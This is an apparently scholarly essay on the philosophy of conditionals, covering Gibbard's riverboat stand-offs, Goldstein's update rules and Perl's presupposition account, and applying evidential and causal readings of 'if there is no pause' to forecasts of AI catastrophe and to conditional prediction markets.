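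The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out another drawback, that truth no longer matters in the usual way. Suppose you warn someone that if she presses a button there will be an explosion, and she leaves it alone. Your warning was not true, but there was nothing wrong with it. So believing a conditional can't be the same as believing that it is true. And if Pete folds, we can't use truth to choose between the notes.

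De Finetti's rule for "and" made it impossible for "If it rains we'll stay in, and if it doesn't we'll go out" to be true. Égré and colleagues use a different rule, from William Cooper, on which a conjunction with one part that is neither true nor false has the truth value of the other part. The sentence about the rain is true, on this rule, if it rains and we stay in. But the rule also allows a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. Suppose an onlooker has credence 0.4 that Pete called and won, 0.1 that he called and lost, and 0.5 that he folded, and is certain that the boat is on the Mississippi. "If Pete called, he won, and the boat is on the Mississippi" is true if Pete called and won, and also if he folded, so its probability is 0.9. The conditional alone has a probability of 0.8. Égré and colleagues accept this, and cite experiments by Santorio and Wellwood in which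 people's reasoning with conditionals followed the same pattern.

Richard Bradley's theory gives conditionals truth values even when their antecedents are false. It evaluates a conditional at a pair of worlds, the actual one and the one that would be actual if the antecedent were true. Suppose that one of two urns contains a prize. "If I pick the left urn, I'll win" is true if the prize is in the left urn, whichever urn the speaker picks. The theory handles compound sentences well, but it makes stand-offs harder to explain. If Pete's cards settle the matter as the prize's location does, then Jack's note was true and Zack was certain of something false. At the dam, nothing seems to settle which way the water would have gone. Edgington allows that it can be indeterminate which world would have been actual, so perhaps neither Esther nor Wesla was wrong, but Zack would still have been certain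 of something false.

### Goldstein's rules for speaker and hearer

Goldstein thinks Gibbard and Edgington give only half of a theory of communication, because they describe the state of mind in which a speaker can assert a conditional but not what a trusting hearer should do on hearing it. His theory is a kind of dynamic semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the information of someone who accepts it. He represents a person's information as the set of possibilities the person leaves open.

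To update on "if A, C", a hearer takes two steps:

1. Check that A is true in at least one open possibility. If it isn't, the update breaks down and leaves no possibilities at all.
2. If A passes the check, remove every possibility in which A is true and C is false.

A person accepts a sentence if updating on it would not change their information. Speakers should assert only what they accept, and hearers who trust them should update on what they say.

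In Rothschild's coin case, Alfred's note says that if the coin was flipped, it landed tails, and Bob's says that if it was flipped, it didn't land tails. Suppose Catherine reads Alfred's note first.

| Whose information | Flipped, heads | Flipped, tails | Not flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred's | ruled out | open | open |
| Bob's | open | ruled out | open |
| Catherine's at the start | open | open | open |
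| Catherine's after Alfred's note | ruled out | open | open |
| Catherine's after both notes | ruled out | ruled out | open |

Alfred accepts his conditional because he leaves a flip open and has already ruled out heads. Bob accepts his for the corresponding reason. When Catherine reads Alfred's note, a flip is still possible, so she takes the second step and removes heads. When she then reads Bob's note, a flip is still possible because she hasn't ruled out tails, so she removes tails, and only "not flipped" remains. She would reach the same result if she read the notes in the other order.

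Catherine checks the antecedent against her own information, so she doesn't need to know who wrote which note. This removes the difficulty about unsigned notes that Gibbard raised for contextualists.

Both steps are necessary. Without the first, the conditional would behave like the material conditional, and Catherine would end up accepting both notes. Some earlier dynamic theories, by Paul Dekker and Anthony Gillies, lack the second step. On these theories, a conditional only tests whether C is true in all the open possibilities where A is true. Catherine's information fails that test as soon as she reads Alfred's note, because she still considers heads possible. Failing the test eliminates all her possibilities, so she could never learn anything new from a conditional.

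### Compatible and productive disagreement

Goldstein says two people disagree about a pair of sentences when each accepts one of them and nobody who leaves any possibility open could accept both. Alfred and Bob meet this definition because anyone who accepted both notes would have to think a flip is possible while ruling out both heads and tails.

Alfred and Bob disagree compatibly, because the possibilities they leave open overlap. For example, both leave open that nobody flipped the coin. Goldstein uses this overlap to generalise Gibbard's argument. Suppose that accepting a conditional were just believing a proposition, and that Alfred's and Bob's propositions could not both be true. Each man would then leave open only possibilities in which the proposition he believes is true, so they would have no possibility in common. Since they do have one in common, the two assumptions cannot both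 hold. One could answer that Alfred and Bob agree about coins and messages and differ over some further conditional fact. This fits Bacon's picture, on which there are such facts, but it doesn't explain why Catherine stops accepting Alfred's note once she has read Bob's.

They also disagree productively, which means that a third person can update on both sentences, as Catherine does, and still have some possibility left open. She couldn't do this with two people who disagree about an ordinary proposition. If one says the coin landed heads and the other says it didn't, she has to distrust at least one of them.

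People can usually pass on a fact they learn from a reliable friend, but productive disagreement is an exception. Catherine can repeat Alfred's note to others if she has read only his, but once she has also read Bob's, she can't repeat either, even though she still trusts both men. Likewise, if Alfred and Bob exchange notes, each concludes that nobody flipped the coin and stops asserting his conditional, though neither has learned that he made a mistake.

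Weatherson doubted that people in a stand-off really disagree. Goldstein replies that his own argument needs only the structure in his definitions, not the ordinary word "disagree". We can use these definitions to check a pair of opposed forecasts. If no possibility is left open by both forecasters, their disagreement isn't compatible, and at least one of them has ruled out what will happen.

### Hearers who are not certain

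Goldstein's rules apply to people who have ruled possibilities out completely. When 5% of the messages go missing, Alfred is only about 95% confident of tails given a flip. He hasn't ruled out heads, so he doesn't accept his conditional and shouldn't assert it. If both men write their notes anyway and Catherine follows the rules, she will become certain that nobody flipped the coin, even though the men's pooled evidence leaves a 4.8% chance that somebody did.

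We could instead try a rule for credences: when a trusted person asserts a conditional, the hearer adopts that person's conditional credence and leaves the probability of the antecedent unchanged. This works in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a medical expert tells you that you are unlikely to be seriously ill if you get a virus. You become less worried about the illness, but no more or less confident that you will get the virus.

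The same rule gives the wrong answer about the coin. Suppose the messages are perfectly reliable and a flip was 50% likely beforehand. Alfred's silence rules out heads, which had a 25% probability. That leaves 25% for tails and 50% for no flip, so the chance of a flip should fall to a third, but under the rule it would stay at a half. Catherine also can't follow the rule for both notes, since she can't adopt two opposite conditional credences at once.

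How a hearer should respond to a conditional depends on why the speaker accepts it. The expert knows how the virus affects people, which is no evidence about whether you will catch it, but Alfred knows that a message didn't come, which is some evidence that nobody flipped the coin. So Goldstein is right that the suppositional view doesn't include a complete rule for hearers, but no rule based only on the conditional could be right in both cases. Someone reading two conflicting forecasts needs the forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers.

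### Denying a conditional

Combined with the usual dynamic account of "not", Goldstein's theory has the same trouble with denials as the material conditional. Someone who denied "If Alex is at the party, Billy is" would be saying that Alex is there without Billy. The suppositional view and the three-valued theory avoid this by treating "not (if A, C)" as "if A, not C". Égré and colleagues find this natural because two people who argue about a conditional both take A for granted and disagree about C.

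Goldstein suggests two ways to get the same result. The first is to give each sentence two updates, one for accepting it and one for rejecting it. Rejecting "if A, C" could then have the same effect as accepting "if A, not C". This leaves his treatment of the coin unchanged.

The other repair is to define acceptance first, and to say that a hearer who updates on a sentence keeps the largest part of her information that accepts it. This seems to undermine his account of stand-offs. After reading Alfred's note, Catherine leaves open only the possibilities that the coin landed tails and that no one flipped it. To accept Bob's note, she would need an open possibility in which someone flipped the coin and it didn't land tails. She has none, so no part of her information accepts the note, and the update leaves her with no open possibilities. More generally, a successful update under this definition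 always ends in acceptance, but productive disagreement requires updates that don't. The first repair therefore suits his purposes better.

### Accepting a conditional after ruling out its antecedent

On Goldstein's theory, nobody who has ruled out A accepts any indicative conditional that begins "if A". Kevin Dorst offers apparent counterexamples. A person can say that she knows both that Oswald shot Kennedy and that if he didn't, someone else did. But she may know that Steph stole some cookies without knowing that if Steph didn't, someone else did. To explain the difference, Dorst proposes that believing "if A, C" requires being disposed to believe C on learning A. If she learned that Oswald was innocent, she would conclude that somebody else was guilty, because somebody certainly shot Kennedy. If she learned that Steph was innocent, she might conclude that no cookies were stolen.

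The first of Goldstein's two replies is that the order of the sentences matters. It sounds odd to say you know that someone else shot Kennedy if Oswald didn't, and then add that you know Oswald did. He suggests that the speaker in Dorst's example makes a strong claim and then backs off it slightly. A remark of Edgington's supports this. Someone looking at a carpet that is plainly not red can still say that if it is red, she has gone colour-blind. She is supposing that she is wrong about the carpet, and so treating as open a possibility she would normally rule out.

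His second reply accepts Dorst's view of belief and points out that it makes no difference to Catherine. After reading both notes, she is not disposed to conclude heads rather than tails if she learns that someone flipped the coin after all. So she accepts neither conditional, as his theory implies. This reply is enough for the coin and the dam, where the evidence is evenly balanced, but it may not be enough for the poker game. Someone who had seen both hands and knew Pete's habits might be surer of the cards than of his self-control, and so still think that if he did call, he lost.

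### What Wesla and Esther know

Perl (2022), in *How to Outfox Sly Pete*, argues that stand-offs, which Gibbard used to support the suppositional view, are evidence against it. In Perl's version of the dam, only two of the three gates can be open at once. Wesla has seen that West Gate is open, and Esther has seen that East Gate is open. It seems right to say that Wesla knows that if Top Gate opened, all the water ran west, and that Esther knows that if Top Gate opened, all the water ran east. We normally can't say that someone knows something unless we accept it ourselves, so anyone who says this about Wesla and Esther should accept both conditionals. But on the suppositional view no coherent person can accept both, because at least one of the two conditional credences must be 0.5 or less.

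One might answer that the speaker is certain Top Gate stayed shut, and so has no conditional credences to worry about. Perl therefore adds a case in which Jane, who is reliable only 95% of the time, told the speaker what Wesla and Esther know. The speaker then has some credence that Top Gate opened.

Perl argues that "knows" here doesn't mean only that each woman has excellent evidence for her conditional. If it did, it should sound equally good to say that John knows that it's probably raining and Bob knows that it probably isn't, but it doesn't, even when the two men have different evidence. Perl adds that a hearer can infer from the sentence about Wesla and Esther that Top Gate stayed shut, which suggests that the speaker is committed to both conditionals. This second argument is weaker, because the inference needs only two facts that the women's evidence establishes, whether or not the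 speaker accepts the conditionals. Wesla's evidence rules out that Top Gate opened and some of the water didn't run west, and Esther's rules out that it opened and some didn't run east. But the contrast with the sentence about rain is hard to explain away, and Goldstein has to explain it too, since he agrees that nobody can accept both conditionals.

Perl's own account is a form of contextualism that adds a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. When Wesla says that if Top Gate opened, all the water ran west, she presupposes that Top Gate and East Gate were not both open. Esther presupposes that Top Gate and West Gate were not both open. For a hearer who believes Wesla, Top Gate could have been open only with West Gate open and East Gate shut. When Esther speaks, the hearer first adds her presupposition, which rules out that possibility. Esther's conditional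 is then trivially true, because Top Gate is shut in every remaining possibility. Both conditionals can therefore be true, and both women can know what they say.

The presupposition is also supposed to explain why Wesla and Esther could no longer both know their conditionals if someone rebuilt the dam so that all three gates could be open together. If both lower gates were open, some water would run each way. If both were shut, no water would run either way, and if only one was open, only one of the women could be right. Perl argues that Wesla no longer takes the position of East Gate for granted here. An open East Gate would now let some of the water out to the east, so she is asserting that it was shut. Without the presupposition, Esther's conditional is false in every possibility that Wesla's leaves open.

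Perl uses the rebuilt dam against Williams, and the objection also applies to Goldstein. A hearer who follows Goldstein's two steps can combine the conditionals and conclude that Top Gate stayed shut, when she ought to suspect that somebody is wrong. But Goldstein's rules are only for hearers who trust both speakers. In the rebuilt dam, Wesla would normally need to have seen East Gate shut, and Esther to have seen it open. A hearer who knows this has a reason to stop trusting one of them before she updates.

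Perl rejects a similar appeal to evidence because Wesla and Esther might each be repeating what someone else told them, so their evidence would be the same at both dams. The hearer can still ask how the first person in each chain could have found out. Perl also allows that, with further details, the two conditionals might be compatible even at the rebuilt dam. For instance, Wesla might have learned that today's operator would open Top Gate only with East Gate shut and West Gate open, while Esther learned that a supervisor would permit it only with West Gate shut and East Gate open. Both could then speak properly, and Top Gate would stay shut. The conditionals are worded the same way in all these cases, but the cases differ in whether both speakers' grounds can be good.

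## Two questions hidden in "if there is no pause"

Whether both speakers can have good grounds depends on what each reasons from. On the riverboat, Jack reasons from the cards to what a call would lead to, while Zack reasons from the way Pete makes decisions to how a call would come about. Dudman points out in *Jackson Classifying Conditionals* that before Pete has acted, each must also expect something to stay the same. Jack expects that Pete will still hold the losing hand when he decides, and Zack expects that Pete will still know both hands.

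Zack also expects the cards to stay the same, but he doesn't use this fact. If he did, he would reason that Pete may hold the weaker hand and would lose by calling with it, so he would be only about 50% confident that Pete will win if he calls. According to Dudman, Gibbard found in informal polls that most people in Zack's place would accept "If Pete calls, he will win", but some would not. Dudman sees no reason to think the minority misunderstood English. On his view, people with the same information can answer differently because the sentence leaves open which fact to hold fixed.

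The words "if there is no pause" can be read in the same two ways. On the evidential reading, we ask how likely a catastrophe is, given that we learn there was no pause. On the causal reading, we ask how likely a catastrophe would be if somebody prevented a pause and left the background facts unchanged. The answers can differ because the absence of a pause may be evidence about how dangerous the systems are, but preventing a pause does not make them safer.

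### A model of the pause

Suppose that Ruth trusts her government to pause AI development if the systems are dangerous, and that Omar has seen test results that prove they are. The numbers below are illustrative. The systems have a 50% chance of being dangerous. The government pauses with probability 90% if they are dangerous and 10% if they are not. A catastrophe occurs exactly when the systems are dangerous and there is no pause.

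| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems dangerous | 45% | 5% (catastrophe) |
| Systems not dangerous | 5% | 45% |

Ruth knows these figures but doesn't know whether the systems are dangerous. On the evidential reading, she considers only the right-hand column. Catastrophe accounts for 5 of that column's 50 percentage points, so her answer is 10%. On the causal reading, she imagines that something unrelated to the danger, such as a court ruling, prevents a pause. The chance of danger is still 50%, so her answer is 50%. Omar knows that the systems are dangerous, so he answers 100% on either reading.

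Ruth's 10% and 50% don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Her 50% and Omar's 100% answer the same question, and they differ because he knows something she doesn't.

More generally, let d be the probability of danger, r the probability of a pause if there is danger, and q the probability of a pause if there isn't. Then:

- evidential answer = d(1 − r) / [d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − q)]
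- causal answer = d

The two answers are equal when r and q are equal, because the absence of a pause is then no evidence either way. The difference between them grows as the government becomes more reliable. If it pauses 99% of the time when there is danger, Ruth's evidential answer falls to about 1%, while her causal answer stays at 50%.

If the government never fails to pause when there is danger, the case has the same structure as the riverboat case. The danger corresponds to Pete's losing hand, and going without a pause to calling. Ruth can now be certain that if there is no pause, AI will not cause a catastrophe. Omar can be certain that if there is no pause, it will. Neither has a false belief, and if they pool what they know, they can conclude that there will be a pause. But this is a stand-off only on the evidential reading. On the causal reading, Ruth is still at 50% and isn't entitled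 to assert that there won't be a catastrophe.

Pooling has a different result if the government is only 90% reliable. Ruth learns from Omar that the systems are dangerous, so she should agree with him that a catastrophe is certain if there is no pause. He learns from her that a pause is 90% likely, which doesn't affect his conditional forecast.

If Omar's tests made him only 90% confident of danger, he could learn something from Ruth. Suppose he had never thought about how governments decide, so his answer on both readings was 90%. Ruth now tells him that this government goes without a pause 10% of the time when there is danger and 90% of the time when there isn't. If the government's decision is independent of his test results given whether there is danger, his evidential answer becomes (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 50%. His causal answer is still 90%. Someone who saw only his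 evidential forecasts might think he had become much less worried about the systems.

### When the absence of a pause is a bad sign

Ruth treats the absence of a pause as good news because she thinks danger would prompt one. But it could instead be a sign of what the government is like. Dynomight gives a similar example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, about the risk of nuclear war if President Trump sent the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. People estimating this risk would consider whether direct combat with Russia could escalate, but also that declaring a no-fly zone would suggest Trump was in a mood to take other risks.

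Suppose, again only for illustration, that a government is equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful government pauses with probability 90% and a reckless one with probability 10%. Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10% under a careful government and 40% under a reckless one, because the reckless one also neglects other safeguards. If we learn that there was no pause, we should be 90% confident that the government is reckless, so the evidential answer is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 37%. If a court blocked the pause instead, we would learn nothing about the government, so the causal answer is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%.

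The evidential answer can therefore be higher or lower than the causal one, and both mechanisms may operate in the same case. Two forecasters could agree about the systems and about what a pause would achieve, yet report very different evidential figures, if one expects governments to respond to danger and the other thinks the governments that decline to pause would mostly be reckless.

### Where conditionals with "will" belong

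We wouldn't need to ask a forecaster which reading she meant if the grammar of her forecast settled it, but philosophers disagree about how to classify forward-looking "will" conditionals. According to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard, Dudman and, at first, Jonathan Bennett grouped them with "would" conditionals, while Jackson, Edgington (who wrote the entry) and Bennett in his later work group them with the indicatives.

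Dudman says in *Thinking about the Future* that most philosophers class "If Oswald does not shoot Kennedy, someone else will" with "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", but he classes it with "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have". The "did" sentence follows from the fact that someone shot Kennedy. *Classifying 'conditionals'* points out that if the "will" sentence only made the same claim about the future, it should follow from "Someone will shoot Kennedy". But a conspirator who expects Oswald to shoot Kennedy, and knows that the plot has no second gunman, would accept that someone will shoot Kennedy and reject the "will" sentence.

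This isn't decisive. The conspirator's only reason to believe that someone will shoot Kennedy is his belief that Oswald will, so he would drop the first belief if he learned that Oswald wouldn't. The same can happen with "did". After the day of the shooting but before any news arrives, the conspirator could believe that someone shot Kennedy and still reject "If Oswald didn't, someone else did".

Jackson's argument for the traditional classification uses the riverboat case. Zack leaves the room before Pete decides and learns nothing more. According to Jackson, as Dudman reports him, Zack is fully justified in saying beforehand that if Pete calls, he will win. Afterwards, Zack should be only 50% confident that if Pete had called, he would have won. Zack's information is the same both times, so the two sentences must differ in meaning.

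Dudman replies that Zack can use his original reasoning afterwards too, because Pete knew whose hand was better and so would have called only with a winning hand. He also imagines somebody shooting Pete dead just as Zack is saying "If Pete calls, he will win". Zack would switch to "If Pete had called, he would have won" to make the same point. Jackson's 50% seems to me the more natural answer once the game is over, but it is hard to find a mistake in Zack's original reasoning. If "would have" allows both answers, the contrast Jackson relies on is at most a difference in which one people usually choose.

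One person can even have reason to assert two conflicting conditionals with the same sentence frame. Morton (2004), in *Indicative versus subjunctive in future conditionals*, describes a bomb seen at a distance in fading light. We have good reason to think it will explode if anyone touches it, though people occasionally leave duds. Live bombs carry orange paint, and our agent Lara, who is close enough to see the colour, would never touch a live one. We can say "If Lara touches it, it will explode", meaning that the bomb is probably live. We can also say "If Lara touches it, it will not explode", meaning that her touching it would indicate a dud. Both are reasonable, and Morton concludes that we can't tell the two readings apart "just by the words they wear".

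He also says that once we are certain Lara won't touch the bomb, we have no use for the evidential remark. The causal one still matters, because nobody else should touch the bomb either. Similarly, someone who is certain that there will be a pause has no use for an evidential forecast about what happens without one, but she may still need a causal forecast to explain why the pause is worthwhile.

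In *Conditionals and Explanation*, Bennett rejects the proposal to reclassify "will" conditionals with "would" conditionals, which he calls the relocation thesis. He starts from the different grounds on which people accept a conditional. Sometimes the antecedent helps to explain the consequent, as when Omar thinks that going without a pause would let dangerous systems cause a catastrophe. Sometimes the consequent helps to explain the antecedent, or a third fact explains both. Ruth's reasoning has this last pattern, which Bennett calls V-shaped. She infers from the absence of a pause that the systems are safe, since that would best explain it, and then infers from their safety that there will be no catastrophe.

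Someone can accept a sentence that looks plainly causal on other grounds. In one of Bennett's examples, a man lives where the road surface gives better grip when wet. He has a document containing a forecast of rain tonight and a plan to oil the roads tomorrow, but he suspects it is a hoax. Rain looks unlikely to an untrained eye, so if it does rain, he will conclude that the document is genuine and expect the roads to be oiled. He therefore accepts "If it rains tonight, the roads will be slippery tomorrow" without thinking that the rain will make them slippery.

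One correspondent told Bennett that this man could safely say "if it's going to rain tonight" but should hesitate over "if it rains tonight". Morton gives a similar pair. A mayor is almost sure that the town manager has commissioned Bill to write a play, though it may have been Chris. She says, "If Bill won't write it, no one will", since it is too late to commission anyone else. Then, when someone doubts that Bill has the job, she says, "If Bill isn't going to write it, Chris will." So "If there isn't going to be a pause" may suggest the evidential reading more strongly than "If there is no pause" does. The cue is slight, and few people drafting a forecasting question would rely on it.

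The classifications have different implications for Ruth and Omar. The table's second column gives Ruth's answer with the 90% reliable government, and the third is for a perfectly reliable one, so that there is danger and therefore a pause.

| View of "will" forecasts | Ruth's answer | Ruth says there will be no catastrophe without a pause, and Omar says there will |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard: they belong with "would" and express propositions | 50% | They contradict each other, and Ruth is wrong |
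| Dudman: they belong with "would" but have no truth conditions | 10% or 50%, depending on what she holds fixed | Each can reason well, and no fact makes either sentence true |
| Jackson: they are indicatives, with the truth conditions of the material conditional | 10% | Both speak properly and truly |
| Edgington: they are indicatives and express suppositional judgements | 10% | Both speak properly, without stating conflicting propositions |

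Gibbard and Dudman both group "will" conditionals with "would" conditionals but disagree about what follows, so the grouping alone doesn't establish the causal reading. The grouping also matters less on some views. Gibbard wrote that the similarity between the two kinds of conditional "hides a profound semantic difference". Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, quotes this remark but favours extending the suppositional view to "would" conditionals, as Adams had done.

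We can't tell from any of these theories which question a particular forecaster answered. It is better to ask her separately how likely she would consider a catastrophe if she learned that there had been no pause, and how likely she would consider it if something unrelated to the danger had prevented a pause.

### Which reading should guide a decision?

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each possible act, what would happen if she performed it. This favours the causal reading. They express the question with "would" conditionals, but Krzyżanowska points out that indicatives often work too. A mother who tells her forgetful daughter "If you do not water this plant, it will die" gives her good advice.

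Jack's "If Pete calls, he will lose" is also good advice for Pete. Zack's "If Pete calls, he will win" is terrible advice, although Zack has good grounds for it. Krzyżanowska imagines Pete overhearing Zack. Pete might work out why Zack said it and ignore it, or he might doubt that he had read Zack's signals correctly, and call.

A government could make the same mistake with Ruth's forecast. She is confident that if there is no pause, there will be no catastrophe, because she trusts the government to pause if there is danger. If officials took her confidence as a reason not to pause, they would no longer be acting as she assumed.

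In the model, the error is large enough to change a legislator's vote. The overall chance of catastrophe is 5% if the government follows its usual habits and 50% if she blocks every pause. A pause is assumed to prevent catastrophe altogether. Suppose she thinks a pause is worth having only if it lowers the risk by more than 20 percentage points. She would vote against it if she used Ruth's evidential figure of 10%, and for it if she used the causal figure of 50%.

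Philosophers disagree about what makes a remark like Zack's useless as advice. Keith DeRose blames backtracking, which is reasoning from an event to what must have come before it. Zack reasons back from the call to the good cards behind it. Krzyżanowska objects that some good advice also involves reasoning back in time. For example, an adviser who concludes that Malcolm should study law if he wants a well-paid job starts from the job and works back to what could lead to it. She also thinks a conditional can be useless as advice without backtracking. When Felicity sees someone she takes for Felix in an outrageous purple jacket, she says that if he wears that jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything, but Felix shouldn't put the jacket on in the hope of becoming more confident.

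The second example is less convincing, because Felix's confidence seems to explain why he would wear the jacket. Krzyżanowska's own account is based on the kind of inference that connects the two clauses. Zack considers Pete's reasons for calling, whereas someone advising Pete should consider the consequences of calling.

She also warns against requiring that the antecedent cause the consequent. "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog" is helpful, although buying the dog isn't what makes it friendly. The causal reading, as defined here, can allow for this because we leave background facts unchanged, including the temperament of Golden Retrievers. Similarly, the causal answer can be high even if the absence of a pause doesn't produce the danger, since the systems may already be dangerous.

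The evidential reading is the right one for other decisions. A spectator who knows what Zack knows should be willing to bet on Pete if Pete calls. A family deciding how to prepare after hearing that the government has chosen not to pause should use Ruth's 10%, because they are responding to the news and not choosing whether there will be a pause. The problem arises when the person who controls the antecedent treats it as evidence. James Joyce, whom Krzyżanowska quotes, makes this complaint about evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. He says it sometimes puts "the pursuit of good news ahead of the pursuit of good results".

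A supporter of that theory could answer that the government has its own evidence about the danger. Once officials know that the systems are dangerous, catastrophe is certain on either reading if there is no pause. So in this model, the gap affects people who know less than the decision-makers. Advisers, the public and people who bet on what governments will do are often in that position.

### What conditional markets can reveal

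In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome, and the organisers cancel the bets if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and such markets determine which policies to adopt. A company could also use these markets to decide whether to fire its chief executive, by comparing what traders expect its shares to be worth if it fires him or keeps him.

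In 2025 Dynomight argued that this doesn't work, because the prices reflect the wrong probabilities. At best, a market on A conditional on B gives P(A given B), the chance of A if we observe B. A decision-maker needs P(A given do(B)), the chance of A if she brings B about. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Traders should therefore pay much less for a bet that someone will die if the bet is conditional on that person having high vitamin D, even if they think the vitamin does nothing. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the first fully general statement of the problem.

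On this criticism, a market on catastrophe without a pause would settle at 10% if traders knew what Ruth knows, although blocking a pause would make the risk 50%. A market can even rank the options in the wrong order. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a similar problem with bailouts, where traders may take the approval of a rescue package as a sign that a crisis is coming and so mark down a policy that would help. Suppose we change the model so that a pause only halves the risk from dangerous systems.

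| Chance of catastrophe | Given the news | If something unrelated to the danger brought it about |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 45% | 25% |
| No pause | 10% | 50% |

A pause is now bad news, because it means the systems are 90% likely to be dangerous. Anyone who compared only the two market prices would conclude that pausing more than quadruples the risk, when pausing in fact halves it.

Dynomight uses an example about two coins to argue that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every toss, and traders think it 59% likely that this result is heads. The coin whose contracts have the higher price when the market closes is flipped, and those contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back.

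Coin A is the better choice given what people know at the start. But suppose everyone will learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price rises, the organisers flip it and buyers collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and buyers get a refund. Nobody can lose by paying less than $1 for coin B. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how traders pushed the price of coin B to about 90% when Bolton Bailey set up this market on the betting site Manifold. The post calls the case artificial and compares it to gerrymandering, a danger that designers have to guard against but hardly a fundamental flaw.

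In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in such cases can be badly biased. He has discussed the problem since 1999 under the name "decision selection bias", and says it arises when traders set a price, new information comes out, and somebody then uses that information to decide. He advises avoiding this sequence. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organisers can run a separate market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options.

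In a second post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices lack. The pause model supports this. Suppose the government relies on a report that is right 90% of the time, and publishes it before the market sets its price. After a warning, danger is 90% likely. If there is then no pause, something other than the report must have prevented it, perhaps a lost vote. As long as that reason is unrelated to the danger, the conditional and causal estimates are both 90%. After a reassuring report, both are 10%.

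Hanson's critics doubt that prices can ever include all the relevant information. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical proposal to build a huge bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste half a billion dollars, but traders might expect the market to approve it only if the economy was strong. They would then pay more for contracts conditional on approval, which would make approval more likely. Each trader treats the market's decision as evidence of what other traders know, so the problem can arise without an outside official who has secret information. It is unclear how often this would happen. The post's only evidence from a real organisation is a set of overpriced markets at Ford, evidence it describes as circumstantial.

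On AI, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Governments may well have secret test results, and they will probably keep learning until the day they decide whether to pause. Hanson says to avoid that sequence, so by both his account and Dynomight's, the price of a bet on catastrophe without a pause would be a poor guide to what a pause would achieve.

Random decisions could fix this, because a coin toss is no evidence about the systems. Hanson describes a decision-maker who rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to settle the policy. In the first pause model, the bets would count only if both dice showed one, and the price for no pause would be the causal 50%. But the overall chance of catastrophe would rise from 5% to about 5.6%, because the coin would sometimes cancel a pause the government would otherwise have ordered.

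Hanson thinks a futarchy would lose less by randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. If a government cancelled 5% of its pauses this way and every bet on no pause still counted, the price would rise only from 10% to about 14%, because most cases without a pause would still be ones in which the government saw no danger. Counting only the bets from random cancellations would give a price of 90%. That is the risk of cancelling a pause the government had already chosen, not the risk of ruling out pauses in general.

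If only a few bets count, manipulation also becomes cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers a contractor who bids up the market's estimate of how well things will go if it wins a government contract. In 1% of cases a coin flip decides whether it wins, and only those markets settle. In the rest, officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. The contractor risks its money only when it wins the coin flip, so it could stake nearly 160 times the value of the contract before the expected losses outweighed the gain. An AI company that stood to lose from a pause would have a similar reason to keep down the price of a bet on catastrophe if there is no pause.

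## Are AI forecasters in a stand-off?

The henchmen on the riverboat met four conditions. Two forecasters who give opposed answers about what will happen if there is no pause are in a stand-off only if they meet the same four:

1. Neither forecaster relies on a relevant error.
2. They have different evidence.
3. The two bodies of evidence are compatible, so everything in both could be true.
4. Pooling the evidence makes the antecedent unlikely.

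The fourth condition is the easiest to check. The antecedent is that there is no pause, so two forecasters in a stand-off who share their evidence should both come to expect a pause. If they still expect no pause after sharing it, and still give opposed answers, they disagree about AI or about how people will handle it. For forecasters who began nearly certain there would be no pause, a clear fall in that probability is enough to meet the condition.

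The two people must also be confident enough to assert opposite conditionals. If one forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 20% and another thinks it is 1%, both expect no catastrophe, and neither would write a note like Jack's. We can still ask whether their numbers differ for the same reasons that Zack's and Jack's notes did.

### 80% and 5%

Suppose two forecasters use the same definitions and both intend the evidential reading, but one says that a catastrophe is 80% likely if there is no pause and the other says 5%. Nobody could hold both credences at once. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of no pause would have to give "no pause and a catastrophe" a probability of 40% to match the first forecast and 2.5% to match the second.

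The same inconsistency appears in betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if there is a catastrophe and nothing if there isn't, but is refunded in full if there is a pause. A person with both credences would buy the ticket for 80 cents and sell it for 5. Anyone who made both trades with her would gain 75 cents at her expense if there was no pause, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

Two people who each hold one of these credences are not inconsistent in this way. Each figure is based on one person's evidence about what happens if there is no pause, and the 5% doesn't show that any of the evidence behind the 80% is false. The first forecaster may still have reason to change her mind when she hears the second's forecast, because a well-informed person's opinion is evidence too. How far she should move depends on what he knows that she doesn't. If she already knows everything he relies on, she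 has to decide which of them has judged that evidence better.

If they started from a common prior and updated correctly, each should also find the other's evidence surprising. The limit on how far apart two such people can be implies that, conditional on no pause, the probability of each one's evidence given the other's is at most 25%, if the two probabilities are equal.

### A book with a conditional for its title

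In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, calls the book's title "neither hyperbole nor metaphor".

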